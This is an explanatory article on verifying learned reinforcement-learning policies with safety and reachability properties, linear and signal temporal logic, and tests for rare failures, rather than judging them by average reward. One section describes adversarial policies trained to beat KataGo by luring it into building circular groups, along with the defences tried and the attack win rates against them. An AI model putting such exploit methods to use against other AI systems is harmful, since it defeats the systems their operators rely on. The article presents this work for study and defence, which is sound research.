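# Testing learned policies for qualitative invariants instead of average reward

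## What a policy is, and what it means for one to have a property

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action.

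Researchers usually judge a policy by running it many times and averaging the reward. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) observe in *VESPA* that agents are generally both trained and evaluated on expected reward, which is not enough when some outcome, such as a humanoid robot falling over, must never occur. Program verification, the field concerned with proving programs correct, offers another way to judge a policy. Researchers specify a condition that every correct solution must meet, for instance that a vehicle never leaves the road or that it reaches its destination from any starting point, and check whether the policy always meets it. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, attribute the interest in such checks to the demands of real applications, since robots often need assurances of stability and many systems need guarantees of safety, which a high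 average reward does not provide.

### States, actions and runs

A state is a description of the agent's world at one moment. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must move to keep a pole upright, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's speed, the pole's angle and the rate at which the pole is tipping. An action is a move the agent can make, and the environment is whatever turns a state and an action into the next state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

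In a given state, a policy either always picks the same action or picks one at random with fixed probabilities. It can be a neural network, a decision tree or a table.

A policy for a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, is small enough to write as a table. Cell 0 is a pit, cell 6 is the goal, and a run ends in either. From any other cell, the agent can step one cell left or right, or jump two cells right (except from cell 5, where a jump would overshoot the corridor). Runs start in cells 3, 4 and 5 with probability 32% each, and in cells 1 and 2 with 2% each. Here are two policies for this corridor.

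| Cell | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, to 2 | right, to 2 |
| 2 | left, to 1 | right, to 3 |
| 3 | jump, to 5 | right, to 4 |
| 4 | jump, to 6 | right, to 5 |
| 5 | right, to 6 | right, to 6 |

A policy and its environment form a closed loop in which the state determines the action and the action affects the next state. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions that the loop produces from one start state. From cell 3, policy A takes the agent through cells 3, 5 and 6, and policy B through 3, 4, 5 and 6.

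The loop matters because a policy's actions affect which situations it faces next. An image classifier's answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture, but a driving policy that drifts left will soon see the road from its left-hand side. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) therefore separate questions about a single decision, such as whether the policy ever chooses "forward" with an obstacle straight ahead, from questions about whole runs. They point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as errors compound.

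Policy A has a fault that shows up only in whole runs. Stepping right from cell 1 is sensible, and policy B does the same. Stepping left from cell 2 wastes a move but is harmless by itself. Together, the two moves send the agent back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

### A mean over runs, and a statement about every run

The return of a run is its total reward, usually with a discount for delay. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted return is

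r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. A factor below 1 keeps the sum finite even when a run never ends, provided the rewards themselves stay within bounds.

The expected return of a policy is the mean return over all the runs it might produce, each weighted by its probability. Evaluators can seldom compute this mean exactly, so they sample runs and average their returns. In the corridor, about 96 runs in every 100 would start in cell 3, 4 or 5, where policy A does well, and the runs in which it shuttles endlessly would have a weight of about 4% in the average.

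A property is a statement about every run from every start state, not an average over runs. Whether a policy has the property can therefore depend on the start set, which is all the states in which a run may begin (cells 1 to 5 in the corridor), but not on how likely each start state is. A policy that fails from cell 2 lacks the property, whether runs begin there 2% of the time or once in a million.

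Some research on safe reinforcement learning keeps average reward as the objective but also assigns a cost to each unsafe event and requires training to hold the expected cost below a limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety this way, but warns that the definition guarantees nothing about the cost of each individual run and that experimenters can only estimate the expected cost from finitely many evaluation runs. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) also object to the approach because unsafe events can still occur. A high return does not establish safety either, since König and colleagues could not verify any of their CartPole policies with near-maximal returns as safe for 200 steps.

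### Safety properties and reachability properties

Computer scientists met this problem decades earlier, in ordinary programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) studied programs in which several processes run at once, so events can occur in too many different orders to test them all. It distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen, and the field still uses these terms. In Lamport's worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the sender never adds to a full buffer and the receiver never takes from an empty one. Lamport proved it using an invariant, a condition that is true throughout every execution. Here, the invariant is that the number of messages in the buffer lies between zero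 and the buffer's capacity.

"The agent is not in cell 0" is an invariant of the corridor under both policies. The only way into cell 0, the pit, is a step left from cell 1, where both policies step right. No run starts in the pit, so no run ever reaches it.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives an exact definition of liveness alongside one of safety. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops simply repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. For a safety property, every sequence outside the set has an identifiable point after which no continuation can bring it back into the set. The states up to that point are now called a "bad prefix", the term Goodall and Belardinelli use. In the corridor, the cells 2, 1, 0 form a bad prefix because no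 later move can change the fact that the agent has been in the pit.

A finite stretch of a run can never rule out a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. The liveness property of most interest for policies is reachability, which requires every run to eventually reach a stated goal. Policy B satisfies this, and its longest run, from cell 1, takes five steps. Policy A reaches the goal from cells 3, 4 and 5 but never from cells 1 and 2.

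That "never" needs an argument, because someone who had seen only the cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 could not rule out a 3 next. In *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a tutorial on his specification language TLA+, Lamport explains that you would have to watch a program's complete, infinite execution to observe that it never stops, but you may be able to infer it if you know the algorithm. We can make such an inference for policy A because its move depends only on the current cell. Once the agent returns to cell 1, everything that followed the first visit must happen again.

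With a deadline, reaching the goal becomes a safety property. Five steps without reaching the goal are enough to violate "every run reaches the goal within five steps." Lamport likewise classifies the requirement that a program finish within a billion years as a safety property. König and colleagues put a deadline of n steps, called the horizon, on every property they check. Their invariance property holds if, from every start state, the agent is in the safe set at every step up to n. Their bounded reachability property holds if, from every start state, the agent is in the goal set at some step up to n. Policy B has bounded reachability for a horizon of five but not four, and policy A does not have it for any horizon.

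A safety property alone is not enough, because a useless policy can satisfy it. Lamport remarks that an algorithm trivially keeps two processes out of a shared section of code if no process ever enters it. Policy A, from cell 1, is similarly safe forever but useless. A reachability property alone is not enough either, since a vehicle could satisfy it by driving on the pavement to its destination. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The full requirement on a corridor policy combines the safety property of staying out of the pit until it reaches the goal with the liveness property of reaching the goal.

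### Qualitative and quantitative properties

Both corridor properties are qualitative, meaning that each either holds or fails regardless of the amount of reward. Doubling the reward for reaching the goal could change the returns, but it would not change whether either property holds.

The definition needs more care when outcomes are random. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and each move has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. Under policy B the agent could slip forever and never arrive, but the probability of n slips in a row is 0.1 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, note that "with probability 1" is therefore a weaker requirement than "on every path". It is still qualitative by Katoen's definition in *Modeling and Verification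 of Probabilistic Systems*, where a qualitative property asks whether the probability of an event is greater than 0, or whether it equals 1, while a quantitative property compares the probability with a threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

The slippery floor does not change the result for policy A. Slips delay the shuttling between cells 1 and 2 without ending it, so the probability of reaching the goal from there is still 0. The verdicts on both policies would be the same if the chance of slipping were 1% or 60% instead of 10%, because they depend on which moves can happen and not on how often. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, a practical benefit is that an algorithm can check a qualitative property of this kind without solving the equations that exact probabilities require.

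Quantitative properties can be far more lenient. In the original corridor, without slipping, policy A satisfies the property "a run reaches the goal with probability at least 95%".

### Testing and verification

Testing a policy means running it to look for violations of a property, while verifying it means proving that there are none. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) divides methods for neural networks this way. Testing methods generate test cases and rely on a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. Verification methods try to prove that the property holds, and if it doesn't, they return a counterexample, which may be a whole run or a single state that the agent reached.

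A single real violation proves that a policy lacks a property, but passing every test doesn't prove that the policy has it. For example, if 20 runs are drawn at random with the corridor's own start probabilities, policy A has a 44% chance (0.96 to the power 20) of succeeding in all of them.

Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* makes the general argument using a computer's multiplication instruction. On a machine with 27-bit numbers there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ per second it would take some 30,000 years to try them all. A sample can miss whole classes of critical cases, so tests can reveal bugs but never prove there are none. A tester who treats the mechanism as a black box can establish that it is correct only by trying every possible input. Dijkstra concluded that one has to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure.

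The corridor avoids this difficulty because it has only five start cells and no chance events. Five runs cover every case, and a tester who recognises the loop in policy A has a proof. CartPole has infinitely many start states, so a verifier must handle whole regions of states at once. König and colleagues compute, step by step, an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every state the agent can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If no state in this set is dangerous, the verdict "safe" is a proof. Such a method is sound, meaning that when it finds that the property holds, it is never wrong about the model under study. The verdict "unsafe" may be a false alarm, because the agent may never reach the dangerous state. In testing, by contrast, a failure is certain but a pass is not.

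## Why a high average reward can hide a broken policy

The case against judging a policy by its average return has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A policy can have a high mean return even if it fails every time from some start states.
2. When those start states are rare, evaluators who sample runs will seldom draw one.
3. Training samples runs in much the same way, so it seldom meets the failures and gains little by repairing them.
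4. A high mean return is therefore weak evidence that a policy has the property.

The corridor arithmetic shows that a policy can have a high mean reward and still be certain to fail. How often sampling misses such failures, and whether training leaves them in place, depends on how rare they are in real policies. Only experiments can determine that.

### The returns in the corridor

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and each step multiplies the return by 0.9. A run that reaches the goal after k steps then has a return of 0.9 to the power k, and a run that never reaches it has a return of 0. The formula r₁ + γr₂ + … doesn't discount the first step, so using it here would divide every return by 0.9 without changing any of the comparisons. The best possible policy jumps from every cell except cell 5.

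| Start cell | Probability | Policy A | Policy B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Mean | | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.866 |

Policy A has a higher mean than policy B and comes within 4% of the best possible mean, yet it is the only one of the three that fails. Jumping saves it a step from cells 3 and 4, where 64% of runs begin, and that saving outweighs a total loss from cells 1 and 2.

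The ranking also depends on how often episodes start in each cell, which is not part of either policy. If cells 1 and 2 together accounted for more than about 8.4% of starts, and starts were still split evenly within each group, B would have the higher mean.

One remedy is to penalise failure. A penalty of 1 for a run that gets stuck brings A's mean down to 0.795, just below B's. But the penalty has to grow as the failure becomes rarer. If only one run in a million began in cell 1 or 2, it would have to exceed about 57,000 to reverse the ranking, and an evaluator who sampled a thousand runs would almost certainly never see a run that incurred it. (Whether a reward can express a property exactly is a separate question.)

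### Six CartPole policies with near-perfect scores

CartPole is a good environment for studying the same effect in trained policies because its reward matches the safety requirement. The agent earns a point for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its permitted stretch of track, up to a limit of 500 points. A badly chosen reward therefore can't explain a policy that scores well but is still unsafe.

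König and colleagues trained 21 decision trees with VIPER, which copies a neural network's behaviour into a tree, and 32 tree policies with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. From each group they picked three with a mean return of at least 490 over 30 episodes. Their verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. The order of the policies by return did not match their order by number of steps proved safe.

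Failing to prove a policy safe is weaker evidence than seeing it fail, because an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, and for some policies the verifier ran out of memory before reaching a verdict. The researchers also simulated the VIPER trees from 100 million randomly drawn start states. They found real runs that broke the safety requirement before step 200 for 20 of the 21 trees, including two of the three high-scoring trees (depths 3 and 10). They report no real failure for the other four high-scoring policies. These two trees are therefore the main evidence against relying on average reward, but they are enough to show that a near-maximal return does not imply safety.

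The depth-10 tree failed from 12 of the 100 million start states. Even if all 12 runs had scored 0 out of 500, they would have lowered the mean return by only 0.00006 points.

König and colleagues found a wider gap in MountainCarContinuous, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The property required the car to reach the goal within 200 steps. They divided the start positions into 16,384 small regions, and on average their 12 policies provably met the deadline from only 55.7% of them. False alarms explain little of this shortfall, since in a separate check 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the deadline. Further training raised the proven share to 99.6%, but the mean return rose only from 84 to 92. The deadline partly explains this small change, because an ordinary episode lasts up to 999 steps and a car that arrives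 late still collects a reward.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a policy fails with probability p on each independent run, it succeeds on all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. For the depth-10 tree, p is about 12 in 100 million, so a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of revealing the fault. It would take about 25 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

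The same formula shows how to interpret a test with no failures. When p is small, (1 − p) to the power c/p is close to e to the power −c, a limit that *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses to explain why random testing misses rare failures. With c = 3, the value is about 5%. So if the true failure rate were 3/n, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n runs. An evaluator who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

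If a policy completes a thousand episodes without failing, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The depth-9 VIPER tree, apparently the only tree with no failures in 100 million simulated starts, probably fails in fewer than 3 runs in 100 million. That bound is impressive, but it limits only how often the tree fails, and it applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs.

Uesato and colleagues give an example in which such a bound requires a lot of testing. Suppose a car company decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company must test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying, and by the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires 300 million miles without an accident.

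The mean is much cheaper to estimate, provided that returns stay within a narrow range. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the error of a sample average. If every return lies between 0 and a, then

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

runs are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true mean is no more than ε below the sample average. For returns between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 600 runs. An evaluator who runs 600 episodes thus learns the mean quite well and learns almost nothing about a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

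A huge penalty for failure doesn't solve this problem, because the number of runs in the formula grows with the square of a, the range of the returns. In the car example, Uesato and colleagues calculate that making one crash cancel out 100 million good trips multiplies the number of test trips by 10¹⁶.

### Why training leaves rare failures in place

Uesato and colleagues measured how rare the failures of well-trained agents can be. In one task, an agent had to keep a simulated human body with 21 movable joints standing. It earned more reward the higher it held its head. Each episode started from a different standing pose and ended with a large negative reward if the head dropped below a set height. They trained five agents for nearly 300,000 episodes each. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluator who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would have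 had to run more episodes than the agent had trained on.

The other task was a driving simulator with randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The median agent failed about once in 1,000 episodes. A search that steered testing towards dangerous starting conditions needed 198 times fewer episodes to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. In a random test totalling 500,000 episodes, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the test could not distinguish between them. To measure their reliability, the researchers ran 160,000 episodes on each version, which took 231 days of processor time. The failure rate rose and fell during training, and the last version was not especially safe. Average return, by contrast, usually climbs fairly steadily.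 The researchers attribute the difference to falls being too rare in training for the agent to learn to reduce them.

Another test that takes little compute is to rerun the agent from every starting state that led to a failure during training. One humanoid agent passed this test and still fell from other poses, because it had learned to handle the failures it met in training but not all the others.

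Training does repair failures that occur often during training. When the researchers trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, its failure rate fell roughly twenty-fold because the change affected which runs training sampled. Methods that hold an expected cost below a limit offer little help here for the same reason. Uesato and colleagues note that these methods suit costs that the agent incurs frequently and were not designed for violations that it may never encounter in training. König and colleagues make the same point about ordinary reinforcement learning, which samples the starts that lead to failure only by chance.

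These experiments covered two simulated tasks with agents from 2018, and more recent agents may fail more or less often. The mechanism still applies to any policy trained on sampled runs, because training gets no feedback on situations that don't appear in those runs.

### Superhuman Go programs and the circular group

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The opponent is part of the environment, so a property of a Go policy has to hold against every opponent, including strange ones. KataGo, a freely available program that learned by playing against itself, is extremely strong on average and plays well above the level of the best humans when it has enough time to search.

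Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network while planning them. Their first attacker tricked a version of KataGo that did no search into passing too early and losing. A hand-written rule against premature passes stopped this completely, but a second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness.

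The second attacker gets KataGo to build a group of stones that forms a circle, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting the researchers judge to be much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

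The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

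In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer David Wu attributes the fault to how rarely circular groups appear in the games KataGo learns from. He explains that the network therefore applies rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups, such as how to tell whether a group is safe from capture, to shapes for which they are wrong. This fits the argument about rare starts, except that how often the fault appears also depends on the opponent. It is rare against ordinary opponents but almost certain to appear against this one, so even a very low failure rate in ordinary games would not have predicted the results against an opponent chosen on purpose.

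### Defences tried up to 2024

From December 2022, KataGo's training included games that began from circular positions. At first these made up 0.08% of its games against itself, and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when that network used only a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker's win rate rose to 47%.

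Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two additional ones in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one of the additional defences, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. They trained new attackers against each finished defence.

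| Defence | Defender's search, positions per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added circular positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added circular positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers used circular groups. Another attacker used an unrelated trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when that network searched 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took only 6% of the computing power used to train the network.

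The defences had some effect. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little effort. But they could not make the repair carry over from the circular groups in the training data to slightly different ones, even though humans find all of the variants about equally easy to handle.

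### Results since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes transformer layers with the more usual kind. It reports that the attacker's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games with circular groups, which Wang and colleagues had supplied. Tseng and colleagues had found known attacks like these easier to resist. Wu told Go Magic that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of shapes to cover by hand.

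In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese Go professional with eight major titles, said on a livestream that humans can now beat the top Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). He was describing a known weakness and offered no new measurements, but his remark suggests that professional players do not consider it fixed.

Agents in other games can also play well against ordinary opponents but poorly against one trained to beat them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched when they played each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, based on a single training run per agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments on the fighting game Street Fighter in which a trained exploiter eventually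 won more than half its games against policies from every standard training method.

### Objections

In the corridor, a perfectly optimal policy would have the property. If a start state has probability q and success from there is worth v, a policy that fails from it has a mean return at least q × v below the best possible. For cell 1 this shortfall is 0.02 × 0.729, or about 0.015, so a policy whose mean return is closer to the optimum than that cannot fail from cell 1.

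To rule out a failure from a rare start, the mean reward has to be very close to the maximum. A policy that gets stuck from cell 1 but is optimal everywhere else has a mean of 0.851, which is 98% of the maximum. If the failing start had a probability of one in a million, the evaluator would have to know the mean to within about a millionth. By Hoeffding's inequality, that could take 1.5 trillion runs, whereas about 3 million would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure directly. The evaluator would also have to know the best possible mean, which is rarely available outside simple exercises. Where start states vary continuously, as in CartPole, any single start has probability zero, so even a policy with the best possible mean could fail from isolated starts.

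Another proposal is to score a policy by its worst runs, commonly by averaging the worst few per cent. In the corridor, policy A averages 0.162 over the worst 5% of runs and policy B averages 0.644, so the ranking is now correct. This works because the failures make up 4% of runs and we know all the probabilities. In the depth-10 CartPole tree, only about 12 in every million of the worst 1% of runs are failures, and an evaluator who samples a thousand episodes will almost certainly see none. The lowest return in a sample can also miss rare failures. König and colleagues recorded the minimum over 1,000 episodes as well as the mean, and they caution that a minimum of 500, a perfect score, does not show that a policy is safe. The true minimum over every possible start would show whether it is safe, but calculating that minimum is a verification problem.

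The average is still the right measure for tasks in which a bad run does limited harm, good runs can make up for it, and the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Examples include scheduling lifts to reduce waiting times and ordering stock for a shop. Suppose the corridor agent is a delivery robot that someone can free whenever it gets stuck. Policy A is then the better choice as long as each rescue costs less than about three quarters of the value of an immediate delivery, and cells 1 and 2 remain as rare as they are.

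## Writing a property in temporal logic

A program that checks policies needs each property written in an unambiguous notation. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. "Linear" means that each formula describes a single run as a sequence of states. A policy satisfies a formula if every run the policy can produce satisfies the formula.

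### The operators

The building blocks of a formula are atomic propositions, which are simple facts that are true or false in each state. The corridor needs two: "pit", which is true only in cell 0, and "goal", which is true only in cell 6. Ordinary logic supplies "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the four operators that LTL adds for time. If φ and ψ are any two formulas, then at a given step of a run:

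- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at the following step.
- F φ ("eventually", or "finally") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always", or "globally") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first step. LTL is defined over infinite runs, so a corridor run that ends in the pit or the goal counts as staying there forever.

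| Formula | Meaning | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goal | the next cell is the goal | true only from cell 4 (by the two-cell jump to 6) and cell 5 | true only from cell 5 |
| G ¬pit | the agent is never in the pit | true from every start | true from every start |
| F goal | the agent reaches the goal | false from cells 1 and 2 | true from every start |
| ¬pit U goal | the agent stays out of the pit until it reaches the goal | false from cells 1 and 2 | true from every start |

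The last formula is the full requirement on a corridor policy. "Until" is stricter here than in everyday English, because the policy must eventually reach the goal. Policy A shuttles endlessly between cells 1 and 2, so it violates ¬pit U goal although it never touches the pit. A variant called "weak until" drops this requirement, and policy A satisfies it. The formula also doesn't restrict what happens after the policy reaches the goal. That is harmless in the corridor, but a delivery robot that keeps driving after its first delivery would need G ¬pit ∧ F goal instead.

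Operators can nest, and their order matters. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write the CartPole task as G up, because the pole must always stay up. They write the pendulum swing-up task as F G up, meaning that from some moment on, the pendulum stays upright. G F up would be much weaker, since a pendulum could satisfy it by swinging past the top once a minute forever.

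### Runs that stop

LTLf is the form of LTL for finite runs, such as a simulation that stops after a fixed number of steps or a plan that has a last action. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* to define when a language-model agent's plan is safe. In LTLf, G φ requires φ at every step through the last one, F φ requires φ at one or more of those steps, and X φ is false at the last step because no step follows it.

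Every formula now has a definite verdict when the run stops, but the verdict can depend on when that happens. Policy B's run from cell 1 satisfies F goal if the simulator stops after five steps but violates it if the simulator stops after three. On a finite run, G F up means only that the pendulum is upright at the last step, because no later visit can count. F G up means the same thing, so the distinction between the two formulas is lost.

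### From a formula to a monitor

To apply a formula automatically, a tool converts it into an automaton, a machine that processes a run one step at a time and changes state according to which propositions are true.

The automaton for ¬pit U goal has three internal states, "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated". It starts in "waiting" and stays there as long as the agent is in an ordinary cell. It moves to "satisfied" if the agent reaches the goal first, or to "violated" if the agent reaches the pit first, and then stays in that state permanently. On the run 2, 1, 0 it goes from "waiting" to "violated" at the third cell, and a monitor built on it can raise an alarm at that moment.

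On policy A's run from cell 2, the automaton stays in "waiting" forever and the monitor never raises an alarm. This is the liveness problem again, so the automaton needs a rule for infinite runs. One common rule, the Büchi condition, accepts a run if the automaton visits a marked state infinitely often. Here the marked state is "satisfied", so a run that waits forever fails.

Marzari and colleagues describe the standard way to establish what happens "forever", which is to combine the automaton with the closed loop and look for any run that fails the formula. Each state of the combined system pairs a state of the closed loop with a state of the automaton. Policy A goes from (cell 2, waiting) to (cell 1, waiting) and back to (cell 2, waiting). The run has returned to the same pair without passing through the marked state, so it will never satisfy the formula, and the loop is a counterexample.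 The difficulty is the number of pairs, since the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

An automaton's internal state also works as a memory. Manganaris and colleagues draw an automaton for a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often. The automaton's state records which office is due next, which can't be determined from the robot's current room alone.

### Probabilities, and "on all runs" versus "with probability one"

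LTL has no way to mention probability. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, puts a probability bound in front of a temporal formula. For example,

P≥0.99 [F≤8 goal]

is true in a state if the agent, starting there, reaches the goal within eight steps with probability at least 99%. Take the slippery corridor, where each move fails with probability 10%. Policy B needs five successful moves from cell 1. It gets them within eight steps with probability 99.5%, so the formula is true there. With a limit of seven steps the probability is 97.4% and the formula is false. (How tools compute such probabilities in larger worlds is a matter for model checking.)

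"With probability 1" is weaker than "on all runs". On the slippery floor, for example, policy B satisfies P≥1 [F goal] but not F goal. For safety properties the two are equivalent, at least when the states are discrete. A run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps. If each of those steps has positive probability, so does the whole sequence, and the probability of safety is therefore less than 1.

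A PCTL formula can hide rare failures just as an average reward does. P≥0.95 [F goal] is false for policy A in cells 1 and 2, where the probability of success is zero. But suppose the model has an extra state from which every run moves to a randomly drawn start cell, as *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) does to represent random starts. The formula is true in that state because 96% of runs succeed. To expose the failure, an evaluator has to require the formula to hold in each start cell separately.

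### Scoring how close a run came to failing

The interesting facts about robots are usually measurements. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, replaces atomic propositions with comparisons such as "speed ≥ 2" and attaches time intervals to the operators. Manganaris and colleagues point out that, besides a true or false verdict, STL gives a number called robustness, which measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates the formula.

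The score of a comparison f ≥ c is f − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative.

Suppose a cart must always stay within 2.4 units of the centre. In a run that visits positions 0, 1.0 and 2.1, the margins are 2.4, 1.4 and 0.3, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.3. A run that strays as far as 2.6 scores −0.2. The first run's score also implies that any run that differs from it by less than 0.3 at every step is safe, even if nobody has tried it. The score does not show whether the cart stayed within the limit between the three measurements.

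Graded scores help a search for violations because they distinguish between runs that pass. If a tester tries a thousand start states and every run passes, true-or-false verdicts are no use for choosing where to look next. With scores, the tester can pick the start with the lowest score, try others close to it, and repeat until a score drops below zero. The search may still get stuck at a start that scores lower than its neighbours but is still safe.

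The score also depends on the units. CartPole limits the pole's angle to about 0.21 radians and the cart's position to 2.4. The angle's margin can never exceed 0.21, so in a combined score the position has no effect until the cart is within 0.21 of the edge. If a run has margins of 0.3 on position and 0.05 on angle, the combined score is the smaller margin, 0.05, which comes from the angle, even though the cart has only 12.5% of its allowance left and the pole has about 24%. Dividing each margin by its limit corrects this.

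### Whether a reward can express the same requirement

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but whether every formula has an equivalent one depends on what "equivalent" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy with one fixed action per state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They find this result too weak to be interesting because training in complex environments seldom finds the optimum, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

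The designer of a learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so Alur and colleagues look for a reward for which, whatever those probabilities are, every optimal policy also has the highest possible chance of satisfying the formula. They prove that no discounted reward achieves this for F goal, even if the reward may depend on the whole history of the run.

For example, suppose a robot has two routes to a goal. The shortcut reaches the goal in one step with probability 90% and otherwise wrecks the robot. The other route takes one step to a lift, which then carries the robot to the goal with probability 10% at each step, so the robot eventually arrives with probability 1. The lift is therefore the right choice for F goal. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the shortcut has a value of 0.81 and the lift only 0.43. Raising the factor to 0.99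 gives the lift the higher value, 0.899 against 0.891. If the lift's probability of reaching the goal is only 1% at each step, however, its value falls to 0.49 and the shortcut again ranks higher. For any discount factor below 1, a slow enough lift ranks below the shortcut.

A translation does exist if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead. The agent receives a reward of 0 per step until it first reaches the goal and 1 per step from then on. The average is then 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success, which is 0.9 for the shortcut and 1 for the lift, however slow the lift is. Swapping the two rewards gives a translation for safety properties.

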